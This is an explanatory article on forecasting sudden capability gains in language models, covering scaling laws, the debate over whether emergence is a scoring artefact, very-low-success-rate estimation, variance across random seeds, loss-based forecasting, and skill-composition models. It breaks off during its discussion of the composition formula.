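# Forecasting sudden capability gains in AI models from theories of skill composition

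## What a sudden capability gain is and why it is hard to forecast

A sudden capability gain is a steep rise in an AI model's performance on some task, from about the level of guessing to competence, over a modest increase in the model's size or training. Researchers have reported such gains in language models since the early 2020s and usually call them emergent abilities. They are hard to forecast because earlier models show little sign of the ability. One theory, which researchers developed mainly on small artificial tasks, attributes the steepness to skill composition. A complex ability requires several simpler skills at once, so a model can't perform it well until all of them are fairly reliable. If that is right, someone who tracks the simpler skills might be able to predict the gain.

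### How developers train a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, start out random. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust the parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. They don't write facts or rules of grammar into the model. According to an explainer from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, programmers specify the learning procedure and discover afterwards what the finished model can do.

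Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, works through the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. Do this for every token in a test text and average the results:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

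A token given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one given 0.1 adds 2.30. Lower values are better, and zero would mean that the model gave every correct token a probability of 1. Some developers report this quantity as log-perplexity.

Compute is the total arithmetic used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters saved partway through a run. Checkpoints give forecasters a series of weaker models at increasing levels of ability, with almost no extra compute. Snell, Wallace and colleagues found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that models of different sizes performed about equally well on a task once they had reached the same pretraining loss, so checkpoints from a single run could replace a set of models of different sizes.

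After pretraining, developers train the model further. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often from one task. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants in this later stage. Raschka usefully distinguishes pretraining, which gives the model knowledge, from the later stages, which let it access that knowledge.

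### Smooth loss and uneven abilities

Loss falls in a regular way as developers spend more on training. Rosenfeld and colleagues found in 2020 that it follows a power law in the number of parameters and the amount of data, and Kaplan and colleagues soon afterwards gave such formulas the name scaling laws, according to the short history in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026). For compute, a typical scaling law has the form

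$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-b}$$

where $C$ is compute, $L_\infty$ is a floor that no amount of training can get below, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that researchers fit to models they have already trained. Suppose $b$ is 0.05. Then every tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the remaining gap between the loss and the floor. The pattern is dependable enough that developers fit it on small, cheap runs and use it to plan expensive ones. Researchers have checked curves of this kind over more than seven orders of magnitude.

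But people outside laboratories mostly want to know whether a model can add, write working code or break into a computer network, and scores on single tasks are much less predictable than loss. The standard reference is a 2022 survey by Wei, Tay and colleagues, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which plotted published task scores from several families of models against training compute. The largest models at the time were far weaker than today's. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, until the score jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs and 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern on the same test, but their jump came at 10^23 FLOPs and 68 billion parameters.

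Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. CSET pointed out that this definition omits two things people generally take the term to mean: that the ability appears suddenly and that nobody could have predicted it. Wei and colleagues include both elsewhere in their paper. On a graph, performance on an emergent ability stays near chance up to some threshold and then climbs, and they held that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted the climb. Researchers have since named this threshold the point of emergence, which is the scale, training step or loss at which performance first rises above a stated level.

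Sudden gains are hard to forecast because scores stay flat before the jump. Suppose five models of increasing size all score 25% on a test with four answer options. Those scores are consistent with a jump in the sixth model, a jump in the tenth, or no jump ever. According to Snell and colleagues, researchers can predict the performance of the next models quite accurately once some models have cleared the threshold and begun to improve steadily, but when they wrote, there was no known method for doing so before that point.

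A flat line can also lead researchers to propose the wrong fix. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example, even at its full size of 175 billion parameters. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed trying a different architecture at a similar size. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general type as GPT-3, with 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs. PaLM scored above chance, so more scale was enough without the proposed change in architecture.

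The threshold also depends on how the model is trained, not just on the task. Wei and colleagues noted that better data could lower it, and their list of thresholds shows how much the training method matters. With only a few examples in the prompt, GPT-3 began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 2.3 × 10^22 FLOPs. When other researchers fine-tuned LaMDA models to write out their intermediate steps, the technique began to help with *eight*-digit addition at 8.9 × 10^19 FLOPs, in a model of 40 million parameters. That is about 250 times less compute for a harder sum, though the ratio is only rough because the two figures come from different models and mark slightly different events. A forecast that gives a scale is therefore of little use unless it also specifies how developers train and prompt the model.

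For six of the emergent tasks in the 2022 data, Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answers, and it improved even among the small models whose scores had not moved. This was a hopeful sign for forecasting, because it revealed progress that the scores did not show. How much of the later jump in scores comes from the scoring rule is disputed. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could not use the loss to predict where the jump would come.

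### The problem in 2026

The 2022 definition is still used, and sudden capability gains are still hard to forecast. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy on a task often follows a simple power law in compute when researchers train models under controlled conditions, but in practice emergent abilities, noisy scores and differences in how developers build their models frequently break this pattern. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Lourie and colleagues that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

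Many researchers now, with good reason, measure a model's progress by its loss instead of its size or compute. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) concludes from the literature that abilities track loss more closely than parameter count, and that emergence often reflects a threshold in loss. If the training data stay the same, models with equal loss end up with equal abilities. Loss is therefore a better basis for forecasts, but it does not by itself show which abilities will appear as it falls further.

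OpenAI's own record is a good illustration. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of the company's models and proposed loss as a shared yardstick for safety standards. OpenAI measures it on a fixed set of its own program code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the values beside the abilities that Pachocki associates with them:

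| Model | Loss | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | usable step-by-step reasoning |
| current models | under 0.8 | large advances in computer security and mathematics |
| a newer model | about 0.76 | groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |

The steps in loss look small. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 37% (as a geometric mean), and a loss of 0.76 raises that to about 47%. You could not tell from those two percentages how far apart a fluent chatbot and a system that settles open problems in mathematics are. Pachocki expects more abilities that will change the field to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but he does not know which ones and says that perhaps nobody is testing for them today. In a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity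 As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly complained that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

Loss also doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase reads the OpenAI figures as showing that almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. A forecaster tracking only the loss would have seen very little of that progress.

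### Why composition might help

Suppose a task requires five skills, and an attempt succeeds only if the model gets all five right. Each of the five is a component skill, a simpler ability that researchers can test alone, and the whole is a composite task. Suppose also that the skills are independent, meaning that success at one makes success at another neither more nor less likely. The chance of completing the task is then the product of the five separate chances. With each skill at 65%,

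$$0.65^5 \approx 0.12$$

and with each skill at 90%,

$$0.90^5 \approx 0.59$$

The components have improved by a bit more than a third, while the composite has risen from about 12% to 59%, nearly five times as high. At an earlier stage, with every skill at 50%, the composite succeeds about 3% of the time, which is hard to tell from zero on a short test. Someone who looked only at the composite would report that the models could not do the task and then, a generation or two later, that they could, even though tests of the five skills would have shown steady progress throughout.

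Multiplicative emergence is the hypothesis that a composite ability appears suddenly because its success rate is the product of its components' success rates. It would explain how performance can stay flat and then climb even though nothing inside the model changes suddenly. If it is right, forecasters could track the components' success rates while performance on the composite task is still flat.

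Multiplying the skills' success rates assumes that the skills fail independently, which may be wrong. If five skills each succeed 65% of the time, the composite success rate could be as high as 65% if they tend to fail on the same attempts, or as low as zero if their failures overlap as little as possible. The product also leaves out combination ability, the ability to apply the skills together, which a model may lack even if it has every component skill. Combination ability must therefore be measured separately. Forecasters also have to identify the five skills before the jump, which is much harder than identifying them afterwards.

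### The ways to forecast a jump

Composition has three main rivals. Here is each approach in brief:

- From component skills: measure each simpler skill alone, project how it will improve, and calculate the composite from the projections.
- From fine-tuned small models: fine-tune weak models on varying numbers of task examples, note how far this moves the point of emergence, and work back to where the ability would appear with no fine-tuning.
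- From statistics across models: fit a formula to many existing models that predicts a task score from a few general measures of capability.
- From signals inside a training run: watch for a precursor, a measurable change inside the model that comes before the ability shows in its behaviour.

Only the first of these methods requires an account of what the task consists of. The others can work without anyone knowing why the ability appears. Even if composition theory is true and explains past jumps, it helps forecasters only if knowing how skills combine lets them predict the point of emergence more accurately, predict it earlier, or make forecasts for tasks where the other methods have no evidence to use.

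Developers choose architectures and training data for abilities that may appear only in a much larger model. Snell and colleagues list them first among those who need forecasts, followed by policymakers, who need time to prepare for dangerous abilities, and investors. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Deciding where to set such a limit would be much easier if someone could forecast the abilities of models beyond it. There may be little time to work this out. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, estimates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the new rate, going from 0.76 to the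 0.70 where Pachocki expects new abilities would take less than five months, compared with nearly three years at the old rate.

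## Defining the jump and choosing what to measure

Before predicting a jump, a forecaster has to decide what counts as one, which score to measure, and whether to plot that score against compute, loss or time. These choices can shift the predicted jump by more than a factor of ten in compute, and some make it disappear.

### The event

In an invented example, eight models take a test with four answer options, so guessing scores 25%. Each model is trained with three times the compute of the one before, and they score 25, 25, 27, 35, 50, 60, 64 and 65%. With a fixed threshold of 60%, the ability appears in the sixth model. With a threshold halfway between guessing and the best score, which is 45%, it appears in the fifth. A fitted curve that stays flat and then rises would bend near the third. Depending on the definition, the compute at which the ability appears therefore varies by a factor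 of about 27.

A fixed threshold is the easiest to check afterwards, and a forecaster can tie it to a consequence. The right threshold depends on who will use the ability. An employer may need a model that succeeds 95% of the time. An attacker who can keep trying and can recognise success needs a much lower success rate. At 10% per attempt, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success.

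Thresholds relative to the best score make tasks with different ceilings easier to compare, and researchers who studied 91 tasks looked at both kinds of threshold. But nobody knows the best score in advance. If a ninth model scored 90% on the invented test, the halfway mark would rise from 45% to 57.5%, which would retroactively move the event from the fifth model to the sixth.

The bend, which Snell and colleagues use, gives the earliest warning but is the hardest to detect. On a test of 100 questions, the standard error of a score near 25% is about 4 points, so the third model's 27% can't be distinguished from guessing. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes about 1,900 questions. For most purposes, it is better to forecast when scores will cross a fixed threshold.

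### Does the scoring rule create the jump?

The best-known challenge to emergent abilities concerns the score. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that models improve smoothly and that researchers make the improvement look sudden by scoring it all-or-nothing. Suppose the loss on each token falls as a power law in the number of parameters $N$. The probability of getting one token right is then

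$$p(N) = e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

which rises smoothly towards 1. If an answer has $k$ tokens, the score counts it only when all of them are right, and the tokens are independent, then accuracy is $p(N)^k$. Here is what that does to a steadily improving model:

| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answer right, 4 tokens | Whole answer right, 10 tokens | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 |
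|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 13% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.70 | 24% | 3% | 3 |
| 0.80 | 41% | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 66% | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 96% | 90% | 0.1 |

The last column falls in proportion to the improvement in $p$. The ten-token column stays near zero and then rises sharply, although both columns describe the same model.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy jumped on the longer answers, but when they scored the same outputs by how many digits were wrong, the improvement was steady. When they returned to exact match with many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula implies.

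They found the same thing in BIG-Bench, a large public collection of language-model tests. More than 92% of the abilities that earlier work had labelled emergent there appeared under two scoring rules. One was exact match, and the other was a multiple-choice rule that gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. When they replaced the multiple-choice rule with the Brier score for Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probabilities a model assigns and the correct answer.

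This is the same product that composition theory uses, with tokens in place of skills. Both versions assume independence, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not really independent. They treat the jump as an artefact of measurement, but a program with 90% of its tokens right usually doesn't run, and the person who wanted it cares about exact match. For this reason, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) object in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* that a smooth substitute score gives little insight into the score people want to predict. The mirage argument accounts for the steep curve, but the steepness still matters. Forecasters can also use the argument by predicting the smooth quantity and then converting it into the exact-match score.

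### When smooth scores are not enough

A score can be smooth because it ignores what the task requires. Lubana and colleagues illustrate this with addition. If the correct answer is 21, then 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, so counting wrong digits gives them the same score, even though 22 is off by one and 11 is off by ten. A model might improve steadily on such a score by learning which digits are common, without getting any closer to doing addition.

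Some jumps also remain when a smoother score replaces accuracy. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. They plotted three scores against pretraining loss: accuracy, the probability assigned to the correct option, and the Brier score. All three stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain value, then improved. This would make sense if a model spreads its probability evenly over the options until it can make some use of the question, because a smooth score would then have no hidden progress to measure.

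Schaeffer and colleagues' survey of BIG-Bench has a weakness too. To decide whether a series of scores $y_1, y_2, \dots$ shows a jump, they divided the total change by the typical step:

$$\text{emergence score} = \pm\frac{\max y - \min y}{\sqrt{\text{median}\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

where the sign is positive if the best score comes from a larger model than the worst. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90%. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the typical step is 10 and the emergence score is 85/10 = 8.5. That falls below the cut-off for a possible jump, though most people would call a rise from 20% to 90% a jump. A count made with this formula may therefore understate how many scoring rules show one.

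Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about most of the early examples, particularly arithmetic. They have not shown that every jump will disappear under a smoother score, and a forecaster can't tell in advance which jumps will.

### Measuring very low success rates

Sampling many answers to each question can reveal progress before the jump while keeping the score people care about. A test of 100 questions with one attempt at each can't measure a success rate much below 1%. In PassUntil, a procedure from Hu and colleagues, the model attempts each question repeatedly until $r$ answers have passed a check by a program. If that takes $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is $r/K$. Hu and colleagues set $r$ as low as 1 or 2 and stopped at around 100,000 attempts, which let them detect success rates of about 1 in 100,000.

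With $r$ this small, the estimates are too high on average. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and sampling stops at the first success, $1/K$ averages about 7 in 1,000. Stopping at the second success lowers the average estimate to about 2 in 1,000. Forecasters should wait for at least two successes and use $(r-1)/(K-1)$, which is unbiased.

Hu and colleagues derived a formula for how the success rate $P$ should grow with model size. Multiply the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, assume that the loss on each of them falls towards zero with the same exponent, and the result is

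$$P(N) = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}, \qquad \ln(-\ln P) = \ln c - \alpha \ln N$$

The right-hand version is a straight line in $\ln N$, so a forecaster can fit it to small models and extend it. They trained models of 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters on two mixtures of data, fitted the line, and predicted the success rate of a 2.4-billion-parameter model at writing code (HumanEval), answering questions about dates, and guessing a film from emoji.

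| Task and data mixture | Actual | Predicted, fitting each question | Predicted, fitting the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first | 5.99% | 5.99% | 6.55% |
| HumanEval, second | 4.28% | 4.40% | 5.19% |
| Dates, second | 0.346% | 0.352% | 0.377% |
| Emoji films, second | 0.261% | 0.311% | 0.238% |

The first row is the paper's headline result, an error of 0.05%. On the emoji task, the one researchers usually cite as emergent, the question-by-question forecast was 19% too high. These are good forecasts of very small numbers, but the target model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest model in the fit, and it failed at least 94% of the time. The experiment shows that progress before a jump is measurable and regular, but not whether the fitted line holds until models become competent.

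Their other result bears directly on composition. Suppose a task has several steps and the success rate of each step follows the formula above, with its own $c_i$ and $\alpha_i$. Multiplying the steps gives

$$\ln(-\ln P) = \ln \sum_i c_i\, e^{-\alpha_i \ln N}$$

which is a convex function of $\ln N$. In plain terms, the easy steps improve quickly at first, and then the slowest step holds everything back. A product of smoothly improving skills can look very sudden on an ordinary plot of accuracy, but on this scale it should slow down relative to the straight line. Hu and colleagues found the opposite on five of eight tasks that required models to pick up deliberately odd patterns from examples. Success sped up. (On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded within the sampling limit, so some points were missing.)

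A simple product of skills that each follow the formula therefore can't explain the results on those five tasks. Composition could still be involved if one of the component skills appears suddenly, or if the ability to combine skills develops late. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task and that a faster-improving one eventually takes over. Their curves fit this explanation well, though they call their own test of it superficial.

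PassUntil works poorly on multiple-choice tests. Random guessing passes a four-option question a quarter of the time, which hides the very low success rates the method is meant to measure. The method also needs answers that a program can check with little compute. Long tasks are impractical because 100,000 attempts at a task that takes a model an hour would take more than eleven years of running time.

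### Compute, loss or date

Policymakers want to know the date when an ability will appear, but compute is a convenient horizontal axis because developers know how much they will use before they start a run. However, better data and training methods lower the compute that an ability requires. Pretraining loss reflects many of these improvements, so Du and colleagues, as quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), propose redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss.

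A forecast can correctly predict the loss at which an ability will appear and still get the date badly wrong. In METR's analysis of OpenAI's figures, Cotra and Denain plotted the losses of 13 OpenAI models by release date and fitted two straight segments. The line bends in February 2026 and is 7.1 times steeper afterwards. Suppose a forecaster that month knew that an ability would appear once the loss had fallen by another 0.05. Extending the old trend would put the ability in spring 2028, but at the new rate it would arrive nearly two years earlier, around June 2026.

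The new rate may not be a safe guide either. A commenter on the LessWrong forum, in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), interprets the bend as OpenAI catching up after it failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then put two years of accumulated research into a single model. If so, progress will slow once the company has caught up, and extending the steep line will give dates that are too early. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, puts the steepness at about four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, and notes that the company's test set is small.

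The rest of the evidence counts against treating loss as simply the better axis. Techkoll reports that two broad measures of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, show no bend matching the one in the loss. Extending either index by date would have given a good forecast. Fitting the index to OpenAI's loss would have predicted an absurdly large gain from the 2026 drop, because the company's models improved a great deal from 2023 to late 2025 while the loss hardly moved. Three METR researchers tentatively explain this by suggesting that models also differ in how well they use a larger number of output tokens, and that progress there raises test scores without changing the loss.

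So the loss at which an ability appears drifts over time. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), Ivanov estimated the rate of this drift for open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal loss, the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The estimate was about the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other data. Ivanov is unsure whether it holds for the leading companies' private models.

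Trends over time also differ between tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to write working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such settings.

Loss is still the best axis for predicting what a developer's next model will be able to do, provided that the post-training and the text used to measure loss stay the same. A forecaster who needs a date should separately estimate when the developer will reach the loss at which the capability is predicted to appear, and should expect that date to be much less certain than the capability prediction.

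### Two identical runs can turn out differently

Even with the event, score and axis fixed, one model may not be representative of its size, because training is partly random. A number called the seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. Researchers usually train only one model at each size, so they don't see how much the results vary with the seed.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit sums. For this main experiment they trained 200 copies of each model size, differing only in the random seed (a counting task had 250 per size). At many sizes the copies split into two groups, one that handled the longer sums well and one that mostly failed. Performance could jump suddenly or improve steadily as model size increased, depending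 on which seed they followed.

The most common result jumped at a certain model size, while the average across seeds and the share of runs scoring above 20% mostly rose gradually. The runs split into two groups abruptly, once a model had three layers or two attention heads per layer (the units that let it relate one token to another). This happened at a smaller size than the one at which most runs succeeded. Someone who trained one model per size would probably have overestimated how large a model must be to learn the task.

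Zhao and colleagues also checked whether exact-match scoring had created the split. The two groups remained when they instead used the loss on the worst token in each answer, a continuous measure that still reflects the need to get every token right.

Training hundreds of large language models would cost far too much, so for a more realistic test they took two small Qwen2.5 models, randomised the final layers and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they couldn't produce an answer in the required format. At 10%, some copies stayed near zero and others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 scored at about the guessing level or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level consistently with the 10% mixture. The split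 appeared again in the loss on the answers, but the ordinary training loss formed a single smooth cluster, so a forecaster couldn't have used it to identify which copies had failed.

In a third experiment, on English grammar, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule and a superficial one based on word order. With six layers, most of the 80 copies always applied the correct rule, and some always applied the wrong one.

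This is strong evidence about small models near a threshold and weaker evidence about the largest ones. In the Qwen experiment, "success" mostly meant learning to answer in the right format, and the copies shared nearly all of their earlier training. The larger model was also more consistent, so chance may matter little once a model is well past the threshold, but forecasts of a jump are about models near it.

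Suppose that 30% of runs learn a skill at one model size and 60% do at the next, and that a successful run scores 80% while a failed one scores zero. The average rises from 24% to 48%, but no run gets either score. A useful forecast gives both the probability that a run learns the skill and the score if it does.

### Stating the forecast as a probability

Many tasks don't follow a predictable curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to pretraining loss. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. The other 28 got worse with scale, rose and fell, were too noisy to interpret, showed no trend, or jumped.

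Small changes in method also changed the results. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another that used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a study whose models covered a narrow range of loss, but a clearer trend appeared when the range was wider. Lourie and colleagues could reverse which of two training datasets looked better for a task by measuring loss on program code instead of web text.

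The 39% figure is a good reason to be suspicious of a forecast that extends a curve from one task and gives a single number. It is not the chance that a forecast will come true, because it comes from one set of models and some of the irregular tasks were merely noisy.

For these reasons a forecast should be a probability for a fully specified event. For example: will this developer release a model by June 2027 that solves at least half of a named set of problems, with one attempt at each and no outside tools? Say the forecaster gives a 70% chance that the developer reaches a certain loss by then. If it does, the forecaster puts the chance of the ability at 60%, allowing for luck in training and for doubt about the threshold. If it doesn't, better post-training might still produce the ability, with a chance of 10%. The forecast is then

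$$0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.45$$

The Brier score can grade a forecast of the jump, just as it grades a model's answers. A forecast of 45% receives a penalty of $(1-0.45)^2 \approx 0.30$ if the event happens and $0.45^2 \approx 0.20$ if it doesn't, while a flat "yes" receives 0 if it happens and 1 if it doesn't. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they actually believe.

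## Computing a forecast from component skills

A forecaster who has defined the event and tested the component skills still needs a rule for turning the test results into a prediction. Three theories provide one, and they give quite different forecasts. In the simplest, a composite ability appears once the model has learned the last skill that ability requires. Another uses the fall in loss to calculate how many skills a model can combine. A more recent theory compares the jump in capability to separate facts linking up into one large network.

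### Circles and triangles

The name multiplicative emergence comes from an experiment with pictures of simple shapes. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models, which produce an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Each picture showed one object that was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which makes eight possible kinds. The 5,000 training pictures covered only four of these: large red circles and the three kinds that differ from them in one respect. They then prompted the models to draw the other four.

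Concept distance measures how unfamiliar a request is. It is the number of attributes you would have to change to match the nearest kind of object in the training set. A small red triangle is at distance 1 and a small blue triangle is at distance 2.

The model learned the kinds in order of distance. By the fourth pass through the training data, its shapes and sizes were roughly right, but it was strongly biased towards red, the most common colour, until about the tenth. Blue objects at distance 1 appeared around the twentieth pass, and small blue triangles appeared abruptly around the fortieth. When Okawa and colleagues added background colour as a fourth attribute, the model again learned the kinds in order of distance.

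Simple classifiers checked the shape, colour and size of each picture, and a picture counted as correct only if all three were right. On this score, the ability to draw small blue triangles rose suddenly. With partial credit for each attribute, the improvement looked smooth, but Okawa and colleagues consider that smoothness deceptive. They conclude that such abilities appear suddenly because progress on the separate skills multiplies.

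This score is itself a product, so the scoring rule accounts for part of the jump, just as exact match does in arithmetic. The rule is reasonable, since a small red triangle is the wrong picture. But a jump in this score doesn't confirm that the three success rates multiply, because the failures may not be independent. Testing whether the rates multiply means comparing their product with the share of pictures that are entirely right.

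One slow skill also determined when the jump came. The model was good at shape and size well before the jump, and the composite score rose when the colour score did, so a forecast from colour alone would have done about as well as one from all three. But the forecaster would have needed to test colour on the right objects. Blue objects at distance 1 appeared about twenty passes before small blue triangles, so a forecast from these easier objects would have been far too early. For small red triangles, the slow skill was shape instead.

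The model failed outright on some combinations. In another experiment, the only small objects in the training set were blue triangles, and the model drew small triangles when it should have drawn small circles. Okawa and colleagues tried to fix this by fine-tuning the model on one missing kind of object at a time. When they added large blue triangles, the model still couldn't change an object's size properly. When they added small circles, the new examples overwrote what the model had already learned about colour and shape. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a little extra training will teach a model a missing combination.

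The check on real photographs was only partly successful. Okawa and colleagues used 15,000 faces from the CelebA collection, with gender, smile and hair colour as the attributes. Learning mostly followed concept distance, but the model learned one unfamiliar combination before the familiar ones, which they attribute to the uneven numbers of men and women in the data. Their classifiers were 96%, 86% and 95% accurate, so even a perfect image generator would have scored only about 78% if the classifiers' errors were independent. The result is therefore fairly weak evidence that the theory holds outside the artificial task.

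### When the last skill arrives

Okawa and colleagues also offer a small mathematical model, and this is the part a forecaster can use directly. Suppose a task needs $n$ skills, and in each training step the model has a probability $p$ of learning any skill it still lacks. The chance that it hasn't learned a given skill after $t$ steps is $(1-p)^t$, so the chance that it has is $1-(1-p)^t$. If the model learns the skills independently and never forgets one, the chance that it has all $n$ is

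$$P = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

To find the critical time $t^*$, when this chance reaches some chosen level $P^*$, take the $n$th root of both sides and solve for $t$:

$$(1-p)^t = 1-(P^*)^{1/n}, \qquad t^* = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(1-(P^*)^{1/n}\right)}{\ln(1-p)} \right\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole step. For $p = 0.05$, the times below are rounded to the nearest step:

| Skills needed | Reaches 10% | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% | Steps from 10% to 90% | 90% time ÷ 10% time |
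|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 14 | 45 | 43 | 22 |
| 5 | 19 | 40 | 75 | 56 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 43 | 66 | 102 | 59 | 2.4 |

The delay grows slowly with the number of skills, because the model learns them all at once and only the last one learned determines the delay. At this learning rate, doubling the number of skills adds only 10 to 14 steps.

When a task needs more skills, the rise from 10% to 90% takes slightly more training steps. It takes 43 steps for one skill and 59 for twenty, and never more than about 60 for any number of skills. Okawa and colleagues describe learning as much sharper when a task needs more skills, but this is true only relative to the training time that has already passed. With one skill, reaching 90% takes 22 times as many steps as reaching 10%, while with twenty skills it takes only 2.4 times as many. Researchers usually plot compute on a logarithmic axis, where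 equal ratios take up equal distances, so the twenty-skill curve looks much steeper. A forecaster who plans by the calendar gets at least as much warning between 10% and 90% for a task that needs many skills as for a task that needs one.

$P$ also differs from the success rates in the earlier five-skill example, which measured the share of a model's attempts at a task that succeeded. $P$ is the probability that a model has gained the composite ability by step $t$, so it can be used directly as a probability forecast. The curve for $P$ is smooth, but a model here either has a skill or lacks it, so in any one training run the composite ability appears in a single step.

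To use the formula, a forecaster could test a collection of single skills at several checkpoints. If the model has learned half of them by step 14, $p$ is about 0.05, and the forecast for a typical five-skill task is an even chance by step 40. Skills rarely have equal learning rates, though. With different rates, the formula becomes

$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-(1-p_i)^t\right)$$

Suppose four of the five skills have $p = 0.05$ and the other has $p = 0.01$. The even-chance point then moves from step 40 to about step 77, only a little later than the slow skill's own even-chance point at step 69. Finding and measuring the slowest skill will usually improve a forecast more than refining the estimates for the rest.

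The independence assumption can also fail. If one improvement inside the model produces several skills at once, the composite skill will arrive earlier than the formula predicts. The assumption that models never forget is doubtful too, since Okawa and colleagues' own fine-tuned model lost skills it had already learned.

Treating the learning time as random has better support. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that the training step at which an ability appears depends on the model's random starting parameters. Larger models acquired abilities earlier and more often, which would mean a higher $p$ in the formula.

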